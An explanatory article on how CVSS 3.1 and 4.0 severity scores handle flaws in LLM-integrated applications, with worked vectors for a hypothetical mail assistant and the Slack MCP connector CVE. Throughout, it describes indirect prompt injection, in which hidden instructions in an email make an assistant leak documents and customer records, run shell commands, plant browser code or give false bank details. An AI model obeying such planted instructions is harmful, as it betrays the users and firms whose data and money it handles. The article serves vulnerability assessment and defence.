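# Severity scores for flaws in language-model applications that reach connected systems

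## How severity scores count damage outside the flawed component

A severity score measures how much harm an attacker could do with a software flaw. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams, owns the standard and publishes the rules for applying it. Companies use the scores to decide which flaws to patch first, and some outside rules depend on them. In the payment card industry, for example, a merchant must show that none of its systems has a flaw with a score of 4.0 or higher (FIRST, 2019).

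Flaws in software built around language models are awkward to score. An LLM-integrated application feeds data to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output to answer users or to act through connected systems, such as a mailbox, a database, a shell or the user's browser. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content the model will read, such as an email or a web page.

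Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that reads their mail and can search a shared document store. An outsider sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant follows the instruction, fetches a contract from the document store and sends the text to the outsider. The flaw is in the assistant, but the leaked text came from the document store, which worked as designed because the assistant had permission to search it.

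A trust boundary separates components that should not gain access to each other without a permission check. Whether this attack crossed one depends on how an analyst divides up the firm's software. If the analyst treats the assistant and the store as one system, all of the damage stayed inside it. If they are separate systems, the damage spread from one to the other, and CVSS calculates the score differently. Under version 3.1 of the standard, this choice alone can change a score by more than two points.

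### Who gives a flaw its score

Each CVE record publicly names and describes one software vulnerability. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor of the flawed product, issues the record and may attach its own CVSS score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose analysts for years scored flaws again from the public descriptions, so anyone could compare the two scores.

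Most records no longer get that second opinion. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would analyse only the records that meet its priority criteria, and would no longer routinely score a flaw that the CNA had already scored. It made the change because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD's staff worked through nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear their backlog. The volume remains high. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by 18 September.

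Users can still email NIST to ask for a separate score, but otherwise the database will rely on the CNA's score, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). When the CNA is also the vendor, the vendor's view of where its product ends will therefore often be the only one on record. Vendors know their architecture better than NIST does, but they also have an interest in where that boundary is drawn.

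The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) fills some of the gaps by labeling every new record under Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SecurityWeek reports that CISA developed this method with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. SSVC uses decision points instead of a number: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. The answers lead to one of four courses of action, which ReversingLabs lists as track, track*, attend and act.

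When those labels indicate a serious enough flaw and the record has no CVSS score, CISA tries to supply one. The CVE Program lets CISA add to a record but not change what the CNA wrote, and it tells readers to follow the CNA's data if the two conflict. According to CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment*, the agency withdraws its own score once the CNA provides one.

Distributors also publish scores. Red Hat, which packages open-source software for businesses, advises its customers to use its scores instead of NVD's. NVD gives each flaw a single Base score, but the real effect depends on how a distributor compiles, configures and uses the code, and some flawed code cannot be exploited at all in the product that contains it. Over one six-month period, Red Hat asked NVD to rescore 311 flaws. By the end of that period, NVD had accepted 40% of the requests and rejected 12%, and the rest were still pending.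 Red Hat chose which scores to contest, so these figures don't measure NVD's general error rate, but they do show that published scores can be disputed.

According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, its analysts assume the worst when details are missing, and they give a flaw published with no details a 10.0. A flaw can therefore get a higher score because the vendor disclosed less about it.

### Severity is not risk

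What these organisations mostly publish is the Base score, which covers a flaw's fixed properties and leaves out local conditions and news of actual attacks. A vector string should come with it. This is a coded list of the values from which the score follows, and FIRST makes publishing it a condition of using CVSS. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* gives the string for Log4Shell, the notorious 2021 flaw in a Java logging library, which scored 10.0. The string opens with the version number and the conditions for an attack:

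`CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`

An attacker can strike over the network (AV:N), with low complexity (AC:L), no privileges (PR:N) and no help from a user (UI:N). The rest of the string describes the damage:

`S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H`

Scope is Changed (S:C), which means the damage reaches beyond the flawed component, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High. Anyone who disputes a score can use the vector string to find the exact letter they disagree with. They can't do this from the number alone, because thousands of combinations of values share 101 possible scores.

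A Base score measures severity, not risk. It reflects the reasonable worst case across all the places where people run the software. In the example above, the assistant's flaw would have the same Base score whether the firm's document store held lunch menus or merger papers, and whether attackers were using the flaw every day or had never heard of it. FIRST expects the customer to adjust for these differences with the Environmental metrics, which cover local conditions, and a second group that covers the state of known exploits, called Temporal in version 3.1 and Threat in version 4.0.

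Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, says in *CVSSv4 is Coming* that organisations rarely apply metrics beyond the Base set. In its 2019 guide, FIRST acknowledged concerns that people were using Base scores where they needed a full risk assessment. Version 4.0 uses labels to show which metrics a score includes, such as CVSS-B for Base metrics alone and CVSS-BTE for Base, threat and environmental metrics.

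### Scope in version 3.1

Before version 3.0, CVSS had no metric for damage to anything other than the flawed component. Version 3.0 added the Scope metric to account for such damage. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines Scope in terms of a security authority, a mechanism that decides who may access a given set of resources and enforces that decision. For example, an operating system is a security authority because it controls which programs may open which files. Sandboxes and applications with their own access rules are also security authorities. Everything under a single authority forms one security scope. Scope is Changed if a flaw in a component under one authority lets an attacker harm something under a different authority, and Unchanged otherwise.

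As an exception, a component that serves only one other component belongs to that component's security scope, even if it has its own authority. FIRST's example is a database that has its own users and privileges but serves only one application. The database counts as part of that application for scoring.

Scope also determines which component the analyst considers when rating harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If Scope is Unchanged, the ratings describe harm to the vulnerable component, the one that contains the flaw. If Scope is Changed, they describe harm to either the vulnerable component or the impacted component, whichever is more severe.

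Analysts also have to decide how far downstream to follow the harm, and FIRST tells them to stop at the final outcome they are confident an attacker can reach. Its guide to version 3.1 gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. The flaw scores 7.5, for lost confidentiality alone, because the description doesn't establish that the attacker could reach a login prompt and use the password. When an LLM-integrated application connects to a dozen systems, this rule is the main limit on how much downstream harm analysts count.

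The remaining metrics and their weights are as follows.

| Metric | What the analyst judges | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27; with Scope Changed, Low 0.68 and High 0.5 |
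| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much the affected component loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The weights go into these formulas, where ISS stands for Impact Sub-Score:

```
ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact, Scope Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
Impact, Scope Changed   = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

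Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score, Scope Unchanged = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
Base score, Scope Changed   = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))
```

Roundup rounds up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If Impact is zero or below, the score is 0. The ISS formula combines multiple losses into less than their sum, so one High loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91.

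Scope enters this arithmetic in three places: the choice of impact formula, the weights for Privileges Required, and the multiplier of 1.08. A real flaw shows how much each contributes. FIRST's guide scores CVE-2013-0375, an SQL injection in the MySQL database, as a network attack of low complexity that needs a low-privileged account and causes Low losses of confidentiality and integrity. FIRST sets Scope to Changed, and the score is 6.4. With Scope set to Unchanged and every other letter left alone, the score would be 5.4. The missing point builds up like this:

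| Step | Impact | Exploitability | Result before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope Unchanged throughout | 2.51 | 2.84 | 5.35 |
| Switch to the other impact formula | 2.73 | 2.84 | 5.56 |
| Raise the PR weight from 0.62 to 0.68 | 2.73 | 3.11 | 5.84 |
| Multiply by 1.08 | 2.73 | 3.11 | 6.30 |

The multiplier accounts for about half of the increase here. The impact formula adds only 0.02 when the flaw causes a single Low loss, and 0.58 when two losses are High. When all three are High, it adds just 0.17, because its fifteenth-power term, negligible for most flaws, reduces the largest values. Which formula applies depends on more than the type of flaw. In FIRST's list of boundary examples, for instance, SQL injection is Scope Unchanged where a web application and its database share credentials.

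The version 3.1 formulas also cap the score at 9.8 for flaws whose damage stays within the security scope (Scope Unchanged). With the worst value for every other metric, ISS is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, so Impact is 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. A score of 9.9 or 10.0 therefore depends on someone judging that the damage left the security scope. Log4Shell, which scored 10.0 with S:C, would score 9.8 with S:U.

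For scores that high, the difference doesn't change the severity label, since FIRST labels everything from 9.0 upwards Critical. It matters far more when the attacker must already have some access. In the next table, every other metric is at its worst value.

| Privileges Required | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Low | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| High | 7.2 | 9.1 |

In the lower two rows, the change in Scope alone raises the rating from High (7.0 to 8.9) to Critical. The effect is larger if an attacker needs high privileges and the loss of availability is Low instead of High. The change in Scope then raises the score from 6.7 to 9.0, which moves the flaw from Medium to Critical.

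Scope has a smaller effect on the scores of many indirect prompt injections. An attacker who only has to send an email needs no privileges, and the Privileges Required weight for None is 0.85 whatever the Scope. Scope then affects the score only through the impact formula and the multiplier, which together shift it by less than 1.5 points. That can still change a flaw's severity band.

The 1.08 multiplier is a fitted constant, not an estimate of how much worse spillover damage is. According to FIRST's specification, members of its CVSS working group assigned metric values and severity bands to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its output matched the bands. They accepted a deviation of up to 0.5. Choosing the wrong Scope value can change a score by more than twice that amount.

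### Why Scope did not last

Scorers have made conflicting, and perhaps wrong, decisions about Scope. NVD used to publish comparisons between its own scoring and that of each CNA. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software* (2022) records agreement on 156 of 224 metric values, just under 70%. For one of the flaws, CVE-2020-4107, NVD accepted seven of HCL's eight values and rejected only Scope Changed, because HCL had identified no security boundary that the attack crossed. Given the other values on the record, Scope Changed raised the score by at least a full point. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Nozomi Networks Inc* (2023) makes the same objection, in the same words, to Nozomi's scoring of CVE-2021-4228.

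Two entries are too few to show how common the problem was. NVD's analysts argued that nobody had named the boundary, not that it was absent, so they defaulted to Unchanged. That default is the opposite of NVD's general practice of assuming the worst when details are missing.

Scope Changed conveys very little, even when everyone agrees that it applies. SC Media's *Stop patching by score*, a 2026 commentary, objects that it doesn't specify which boundary the attacker crossed or what authority the attacker holds afterwards. Its example is CVE-2026-76460, a flaw in Cisco's Identity Services Engine. The flaw's vector has Scope Changed, but readers learn only from a note further down that an attacker can run commands as root, the most powerful account on the machine.

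FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 on 1 November 2023 and removed the Scope metric. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists the removal among changes meant to make scores consistent in situations that analysts had found ambiguous. Security vendors had criticized Scope more bluntly while the draft was open for comment. Qualys' *CVSSv4 Public Preview Announcement* (2023) said the metric's lack of clarity had led different product providers to score inconsistently. Tenable called it confusing and hard to measure, and expected frequent CVSS users to celebrate its removal.

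### Two sets of losses in version 4.0

Version 4.0 replaces Scope with two sets of impact ratings. VC, VI and VA rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, which is the system that contains the flaw. SC, SI and SA rate the same losses in subsequent systems, meaning any systems outside the vulnerable one that suffer harm. Each of the six can be High, Low or None. Analysts no longer have to score only the component that suffered the greater loss, and readers can tell from the vector whether the harm was in the vulnerable system, in subsequent systems or in both.

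FIRST's guides score the MySQL flaw under both versions, which allows a direct comparison of the vectors. The impact part of the older vector reads S:C/C:L/I:L/A:N. This shows that the flaw harmed something across a boundary, but not whether it also harmed the database server itself. In version 4.0 the same part reads VC:N/VI:N/VA:N/SC:L/SI:L/SA:N, which shows that all of the counted damage fell outside the vulnerable system. The score is 5.1 instead of 6.4, but the two were calculated differently, since version 4.0 replaced the formula with a ranking by experts.

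To score damage outside the flawed component, scorers must first decide where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) bases this decision on the "system of interest", which it defines as computing logic that runs in an environment with "a coherent function and set of security policies". The specification takes the customer's point of view, so a product or solution that serves a purpose for the customer counts as a system. Examples include servers, workstations and containerised services. The flaw may be in any one of the system's components. Scorers record harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system under VC, VI and VA, and the same kinds of harm outside it under SC, SI and SA.

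FIRST illustrates the boundary between vulnerable and subsequent systems with a smart speaker that relies on a database nothing else uses. Because the database exclusively serves the speaker, the two together form the system of interest, and both count as the vulnerable system. If a flaw in the database makes the speaker malfunction, the malfunction is damage to the vulnerable system, not to a subsequent one. All three subsequent-system metrics stay at None unless something else is also harmed.

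In CVSS version 4.0, FIRST changed how analysts record damage inside and outside the flawed component, but analysts still have to decide where the boundary lies. In version 3.1 they looked for the authority that controls access, while in 4.0 they look for a shared function and shared policies. Both versions count a component as part of an application if only that application uses it. Version 3.1 does this through its exception for single-application databases.

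If a vendor builds a search index for its assistant and no other program reads it, the index belongs to the assistant, just as the database belongs to the speaker. The firm's document store is harder to classify because FIRST's definition allows two readings. Employees open the store without the assistant, and other programs probably do too, so the contract that went to the outsider looks like a loss to a subsequent system. But if one vendor sells the assistant and the store as parts of a single office suite, with one login and one set of access rules, that vendor can argue that the customer bought one system with one function, and that the contract never left it until the assistant sent it out.

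## A mail assistant scored under CVSS 4.0, one boundary at a time

The document store is hard to place because it fits two descriptions. Other connections are easier, and FIRST's user guide for version 4.0 gives eleven short examples of where a vulnerable system ends. To test how well those examples apply, this section removes the document store from the same mail assistant and gives it one other connection at a time: a database that nothing else uses, a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the employee's browser, an employee who believes a false answer, and a customer-records service with its own accounts.

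The attack stays the same: while summarising an employee's mail, the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an outsider's email. Real models obey only some of the time, but assume that this one always does. Assume too that the only damage is what the outsider does through the connection in question. Every full vector for the assistant then begins with this string, which describes how the attack works, and the shorter strings below complete it with the six losses:

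`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P`

Anyone can send an email, so the attacker needs no privileges. Attack Complexity is Low because the assistant has no filter to evade. Attack Requirements (AT), a new metric in version 4.0, covers conditions that an attack needs but that aren't security measures, such as winning a race between two processes. An analyst scoring a real assistant could argue that the model's randomness justifies Present (AT:P), since FIRST uses that value for attacks that may succeed only occasionally. But FIRST's examples are race conditions and intercepted network traffic, which aren't much like a model's randomness.

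User Interaction now has three values. Passive (UI:P) fits here because the employee has to ask for the summary but doesn't override any warning. The value would be None if the assistant processed mail as it arrived, and Active if it asked the employee to approve a suspicious action.

Even Attack Vector depends on a boundary between systems. FIRST tells analysts to choose Network if the flawed system itself receives the malicious data over the network, and Local if a separate system receives the data and passes it on. This assistant fetches its own mail from the server, so its Attack Vector is Network (AV:N).

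### Where FIRST's examples give an answer

The database holds old mail, and the hidden instruction makes the assistant search it and send the results to the outsider. FIRST's closest example is the SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web application's input. Version 4.0 keeps the earlier rule: a database that shares the application's credentials isn't usually a subsequent system. The assistant's database has no other users at all, so the whole loss belongs to the vulnerable system:

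`VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

Now suppose the assistant can run commands on its own server. The outsider can read files, change them and stop the machine. FIRST's example is a simple PDF reader: a victim opens a malicious document, and the attacker gets at other files on the same operating system. FIRST counts no subsequent impact, because the reader has no access rules separate from those of the operating system. The same goes for an assistant with no rules of its own:

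`VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

Adding access rules changes whether damage counts as subsequent impact. FIRST also describes a web application that lets users edit pages only in its own folder. If an attacker uses a flaw in it to reach unrelated operating-system files, FIRST counts subsequent impact. So if developers confine the assistant to one project folder and the outsider gets past the restriction, SC, SI and SA all become High for damage that would otherwise have counted as internal. The vendor then gets a worse vector than if it had left the assistant unrestricted.

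A sandbox is a stronger restriction. The assistant's commands run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, which the developers can throw away afterwards. As long as the sandbox holds, the outsider can read and damage only some temporary files:

`VC:L/VI:L/VA:L/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

If the outsider breaks out, FIRST's virtual-machine example applies. When a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read or delete files on the host, FIRST counts harm to the host as a subsequent system and to the virtual machine as the vulnerable one. An outsider who can run any command on the host gets the worst value for all six losses:

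`VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H`

A hidden instruction alone doesn't let an attacker escape a virtual machine, so this attack also needs a flaw in the sandbox. FIRST lets analysts score a chain of flaws as one attack. They combine the ease of exploiting the flaw that lets the attacker in with the impact of the most damaging flaw, and they should also list each flaw's own score. The vector above is for the whole chain, so publishing it as the assistant's would be a mistake.

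The browser comes next. If a hidden instruction can make the assistant put active code into an answer, the employee's browser will run it. This is cross-site scripting, and FIRST counts it as damage to a subsequent system, because the flaw is in the web application but the data at risk is in the visitor's browser. FIRST has also published a worked example, which contributors to XWiki, an open-source wiki, discuss in *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*. It rates the browser's losses of confidentiality and integrity as Low:

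`VC:N/VI:N/VA:N/SC:L/SI:L/SA:N`

People who score flaws for their own projects don't find this obvious. One contributor to *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories* asked a chatbot why the server itself has no losses in FIRST's example, and still found the reasoning strange.

The employee in front of the browser counts for less than the browser does. Suppose the hidden instruction makes the assistant report false bank details for a supplier, and the employee pays the wrong account. FIRST's example is a crashed web server: the people who can't reach it suffer only a "secondary" impact, because users aren't part of a subsequent system. That leaves the false answer itself, a loss of integrity in the assistant:

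`VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

The size of the payment does not justify rating the integrity loss High. FIRST reserves High for a total loss of integrity or a serious consequence to the vulnerable system, which here is the assistant, and losing the money did not harm the assistant. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists monetary losses among the factors outside CVSS.

### Whose permission counts

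The customer-records service has its own accounts and its own rules about who may see which customer. The firm has given the assistant a token, which the service accepts in place of a password, so that the assistant can look up customers for staff. The hidden instruction makes the assistant look up a customer and send the record to the outsider.

One of FIRST's examples seems to cover this. An application gives its users restricted access to resources it shares with other components, such as system files. An attacker exploits a flaw to reach resources that should have been off limits. FIRST counts no subsequent impact, because there was already a "valid path across the trust boundary". The assistant's token looks like such a path, since the firm issued it to let the assistant cross that boundary.

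A vendor who wants to score SC:N can make a decent case. The outsider's lack of any right to the record doesn't defeat it, because the attacker in FIRST's example had no right to the files either. FIRST's glossary also defines a subsequent system as one whose security policy the attack violates. The service's policy is to answer anyone who presents a valid token, and it followed that policy when it checked the assistant's token and answered.

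Vendors also have a practical reason to leave out damage done through a valid token. Customers choose which services to connect, so a vendor that counted them all would have to score systems it had never seen, and each new connector could raise the score of an old flaw. Without counting that damage, vendors can still distinguish a hijacked assistant from one whose flaw lets an attacker forge a token or exceed its permissions.

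One reason to score SC:H is that the outsider never held the permission. In FIRST's example the valid path belongs to the application's users, and the glossary defines a user as an authorized person, but the outsider has no account with the assistant or the service. FIRST also tells analysts to count any increase in access that results from the attack. The assistant could read the same records before and after the email, but the outsider could read none before it and some after.

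The policy argument is also weaker than it looks. FIRST's definition of a security policy covers an organisation's rules as well as a system's, and no firm's rules allow sending customer records to strangers. FIRST defines confidentiality as limiting disclosure to authorized users, whatever checks the request passed.

Cross-site scripting is the strongest evidence for SC:H. A browser is built to run code from the site it is visiting, so the attacker's code arrives by a valid path and passes the browser's checks. FIRST's own cross-site scripting example still counts the browser as a subsequent system, so FIRST does not treat a valid path as always ruling out subsequent impact.

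For a service with its own accounts, SC:H is the better reading. The valid-path example is about resources that several components share, and illustrates them only with operating-system files. But it is short, and none of the eleven examples involves software that acts on someone's behalf. A vendor who chooses SC:N is relying on a different example, and FIRST hasn't said which should take precedence.

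The token's access rights also matter. A token with only the employee's own rights gives the outsider only records the employee could have opened. If the token belongs to an account that can see every customer, the outsider may get records the employee could not have opened, which makes it hard to say that the service's rules still held.

An analyst who accepts the valid-path argument still has to record the leak somewhere. If the record belongs to the service and the service suffered no impact, all six losses are None. Debian's *CVSS::v4*, a software module that calculates version 4.0 scores, then returns 0.0. FIRST's glossary rules out a 0.0 for any system whose users or operators must act to deal with the flaw. The loss therefore has to go to the assistant, which produces the same vector as the private database:

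`VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

An analyst who assigns the loss to the service alone would write:

`VC:N/VI:N/VA:N/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N`

There is also a case for counting it in both places, because the assistant was holding a copy of the record when it leaked:

`VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N`

### From a vector to a number

Version 3.1 calculates a score from weights. Version 4.0 looks it up in a table and then makes a small correction. There are about 15 million possible combinations of Base, Threat and Environmental values, far too many for anyone to rank, so FIRST sorted them into 270 sets of roughly equal severity, called MacroVectors. Each set has a six-digit code, in which 0 is the most severe level:

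| Digit | Metrics | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AV, PR, UI | Network attack, no privileges, no interaction | At least one of those three, but not all, and not a Physical attack | Anything else |
| 2 | AC, AT | Low complexity and no requirements | Anything else | – |
| 3 | VC, VI, VA | VC and VI both High | Any other High loss | No High loss |
| 4 | SC, SI, SA | Danger to human safety | At least one High loss | No High loss |
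| 5 | Exploit Maturity | Attacks reported, or no information | Public demonstration code only | Neither |
| 6 | VC, VI, VA and how much the customer needs them | A High loss where the customer's need is High | Anything else | – |

The third and sixth digits overlap and allow only five combinations, so there are 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets. A Base score can use only 36 of these, because it takes the default values for the Threat and Environmental metrics and can't include danger to human safety.

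Experts from FIRST's working group then compared the sets with one another. FIRST ranked the sets from least to most severe by running these judgments through Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players from the results of their games. Five of the group's more than 30 members marked where they thought Medium, High and Critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. A clustering algorithm then fitted the sets in each band to the scores available there. A one-point gap between two sets therefore reflects how consistently the experts judged one set worse than another, rather than a measured amount of harm, after FIRST had fitted the results into the severity bands of version 3.

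SC, SI and SA affect only the fourth digit of a Base score, and that digit changes only if at least one of them is High. khulnasoft's *Update cvss.js*, a revision to a calculator's code, includes a copy of FIRST's table. In the extract below, the attack comes over the network, is easy to carry out and needs no privileges.

| Loss in the vulnerable system | UI:P, no High loss outside | UI:P, a High loss outside | UI:N, no High loss outside | UI:N, a High loss outside |
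|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC and VI both High | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Another High loss | 7.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| No High loss | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

One loss rated High outside the vulnerable system adds 0.5 to 1.4 points to the score. In three of the six pairs, it also moves the flaw into a higher severity band.

Each figure is the score of the most severe vector in its set. For a milder vector, the method calculates how far the vector falls below the most severe one in each group of metrics, as a fraction of the range within the set. It multiplies that fraction by the gap between this set's score and that of the next set down. It then averages the results across the groups and subtracts the average from the set's score. If a group has no lower set, the method leaves it out of the average.

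No set lies below "no High loss outside", so rating the outside loss Low or None produces the same score. FIRST's guide describes a requirement that any change in a metric should move the score by at least 0.1, but the method doesn't meet it in this part of the scale. An analyst who agrees that the attack crossed a boundary, but rates the damage beyond it as Low, usually adds nothing to the score.

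The assistant's connections fall into these sets:

| Connection and outcome | Losses | Set | Set's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private database leaks | VC:H | 101200 | 7.2 |
| Shell on the same host | VC:H, VI:H, VA:H | 100200 | 8.7 |
| Shell in a sandbox that holds | VC:L, VI:L, VA:L | 102201 | 5.3 |
| Shell in a sandbox that fails | All six High | 100100 | 9.4 |
| Code runs in the browser | SC:L, SI:L | 102201 | 5.3 |
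| Employee believes a false answer | VI:L | 102201 | 5.3 |
| Customer record leaks, counted inside | VC:H | 101200 | 7.2 |
| Customer record leaks, counted outside | SC:H | 102101 | 6.5 |
| Customer record leaks, counted in both | VC:H, SC:H | 101100 | 8.6 |

The correction lowers the database score and the three customer-record scores by at most 0.3 and doesn't change their order. The other five scores need no correction.

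In the customer-record rows, moving the whole loss from the assistant to the service lowers the score, whereas in version 3.1 deciding that damage had crossed a boundary raised it. The experts judged a serious loss in the vulnerable system to be worse than the same loss elsewhere, so the boundary adds to the score only if the analyst counts harm on both sides. A vendor who wanted a low score would therefore do better to attribute the whole loss to the service.

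The project-folder restriction can also raise the score. If an outsider gets past it and takes over the server, the score is 9.4, compared with 8.7 if there had been no restriction. Even if the analyst raises Attack Complexity to High because the outsider had to defeat a defence, the score is 9.0.

Other judgments can change the score as much as the choice of boundary does. If the assistant read mail without being asked, the score for the private database set would rise from 7.2 to 8.8. If the analyst chose AT:P because the model follows the attacker's instructions only sometimes, the score would instead fall to 6.1.

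FIRST's documents give slightly different scores for the MySQL flaw, CVE-2013-0375. The user guide lists 5.1, but the flaw's vector belongs to set 102201, which the table scores at 5.3, and no correction applies. The guide probably reflects an earlier version of the table. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* avoids such small discrepancies by using the MacroVector only to look up a severity label, with no numerical score.

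### What a customer can change

The Environmental metrics let a customer replace any Base value with one that fits its own systems. A customer that disagrees with the vendor about the boundary can override SC, SI and SA with MSC, MSI and MSA, where M stands for Modified.

Suppose the vendor accepts the valid-path argument and publishes SC:N. A firm that has connected the assistant to sensitive customer records can add its own judgment at the end of the vector:

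`VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N/MSC:H`

That moves the flaw from the set scored at 7.2 to the one scored at 8.6. A firm can also lower the score. If the vendor has published SC:H but the firm's token gives access only to a list of office addresses, MSC:L moves the flaw back to the set scored at 7.2. FIRST intends these metrics mainly for recording local defences, but it explicitly allows customers to raise a score with them.

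The Security Requirements are less useful here. They record how much a firm needs confidentiality, integrity and availability, but they apply only to the vulnerable system. They also default to High, so changing them can only lower a score. A firm can't use them to say that the records in a connected service are unusually valuable.

Physical injury affects the score only through the Environmental metrics. If a loss of integrity or availability in the vulnerable system would predictably injure someone, the customer can set MSI or MSA to a special value, Safety (S). FIRST takes its threshold from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. The injury must be at least "marginal", which means major injuries to one or more people.

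In a hospital, the same kind of false answer could tell a nurse the wrong dose of a drug. The vendor's Base score would still be 5.3, because the nurse and the patient aren't systems. If the hospital judges a major injury predictable, it adds MSI:S, and the flaw moves to a set whose top score is 8.3. The firm that paid the wrong supplier can't make a similar adjustment, because Safety doesn't cover money. Vendors can warn about injuries in an optional Supplemental metric, also called Safety, but it doesn't affect the score.

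All of this depends on customers doing the work, and by Tenable's account few of them do.

### Two records that both score 9.3

In 2025, a single flaw in a Slack connector raised most of these questions. Anthropic had published the connector as a sample for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. It let an AI agent read and post messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches the page to show a preview. An attacker who could get a hidden instruction in front of the agent could make it post a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address. Slack would then send that data to the server when it fetched the page.

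Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, written by the researcher who found the flaw, explains that users might have thought themselves safe because they could limit the connector to a single private channel and assume that nothing posted there would leave the company. The researcher reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Two days later, Anthropic archived the connector and left it unpatched. It had more than 14,000 downloads a week at the time.

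The security firm VulnCheck, acting as CNA, issued CVE-2025-34072 on 2 July with a score of 9.3. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records the vector. It opens like the mail assistant's, but with UI:N in place of UI:P, and lists these losses:

`VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H`

No second opinion is available, since NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) shows only VulnCheck's score.

SC:H is easy to defend because the stolen data could come from another Slack channel or a file of passwords on a developer's machine, and neither belongs to the connector. The valid-path argument is also weaker here than for the customer-records service, because the firm's permission for the agent to post in a channel didn't extend to the attacker's server.

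SI:H and SA:H, however, look wrong under FIRST's rule about final outcomes. They mean that the attacker could cause a total or otherwise serious loss of integrity and availability in another system. The record describes only stolen data. The agent does post an unwanted message, which might justify SI:L, but no service stops working. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* classifies the flaw as information disclosure and gives no reason for either rating. CISA's SSVC label for the same record lists the technical impact as "partial".

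They make almost no difference to the score. The vector belongs to set 001100, which the table puts at 9.3. VC:H alone is three steps below the worst case for the vulnerable system, out of a possible eight, and the next set down is 0.1 lower. Averaged over the five groups that have a lower set, the correction is tiny:

`9.3 − (0.1 × 3/8) / 5 = 9.2925, which rounds to 9.3`

Changing SI and SA to None would subtract only another 0.08 before rounding, because SC:H alone keeps the flaw in the same set.

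The score depends far more on where VulnCheck counted the leak. VulnCheck recorded a High loss of confidentiality both inside and outside the vulnerable system. The leak would belong to a set scored at 8.8 if it were counted only inside the system, or to one scored at 7.9 if it were counted only outside. Either choice would have lowered the flaw's rating from Critical to High.

A different judgment about user interaction would also change the score. VulnCheck chose UI:N, but both of the researcher's demonstrations begin with a person asking an agent to look at a malicious file. That is at least Passive interaction, which would cap the score at 8.6. UI:N fits agents that run unattended. Software libraries pose a similar problem because their effects depend on the programs that use them. FIRST's guidance on libraries tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case and state the assumption,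 but VulnCheck's record doesn't state one.

The researcher's own score was 7.5, given without a vector. Under version 3.1, that is the score for a network attack that affects only confidentiality and stays within the security scope. The researcher also asked several chatbots out of curiosity. ChatGPT and Grok returned Scope Changed, Gemini returned SC:H under version 4.0, and all three scored a loss of confidentiality only. Their arithmetic is unreliable, since Gemini reported 8.7 for a vector whose set has a maximum of 8.6, but they followed FIRST's rules on integrity and availability more closely than VulnCheck did.

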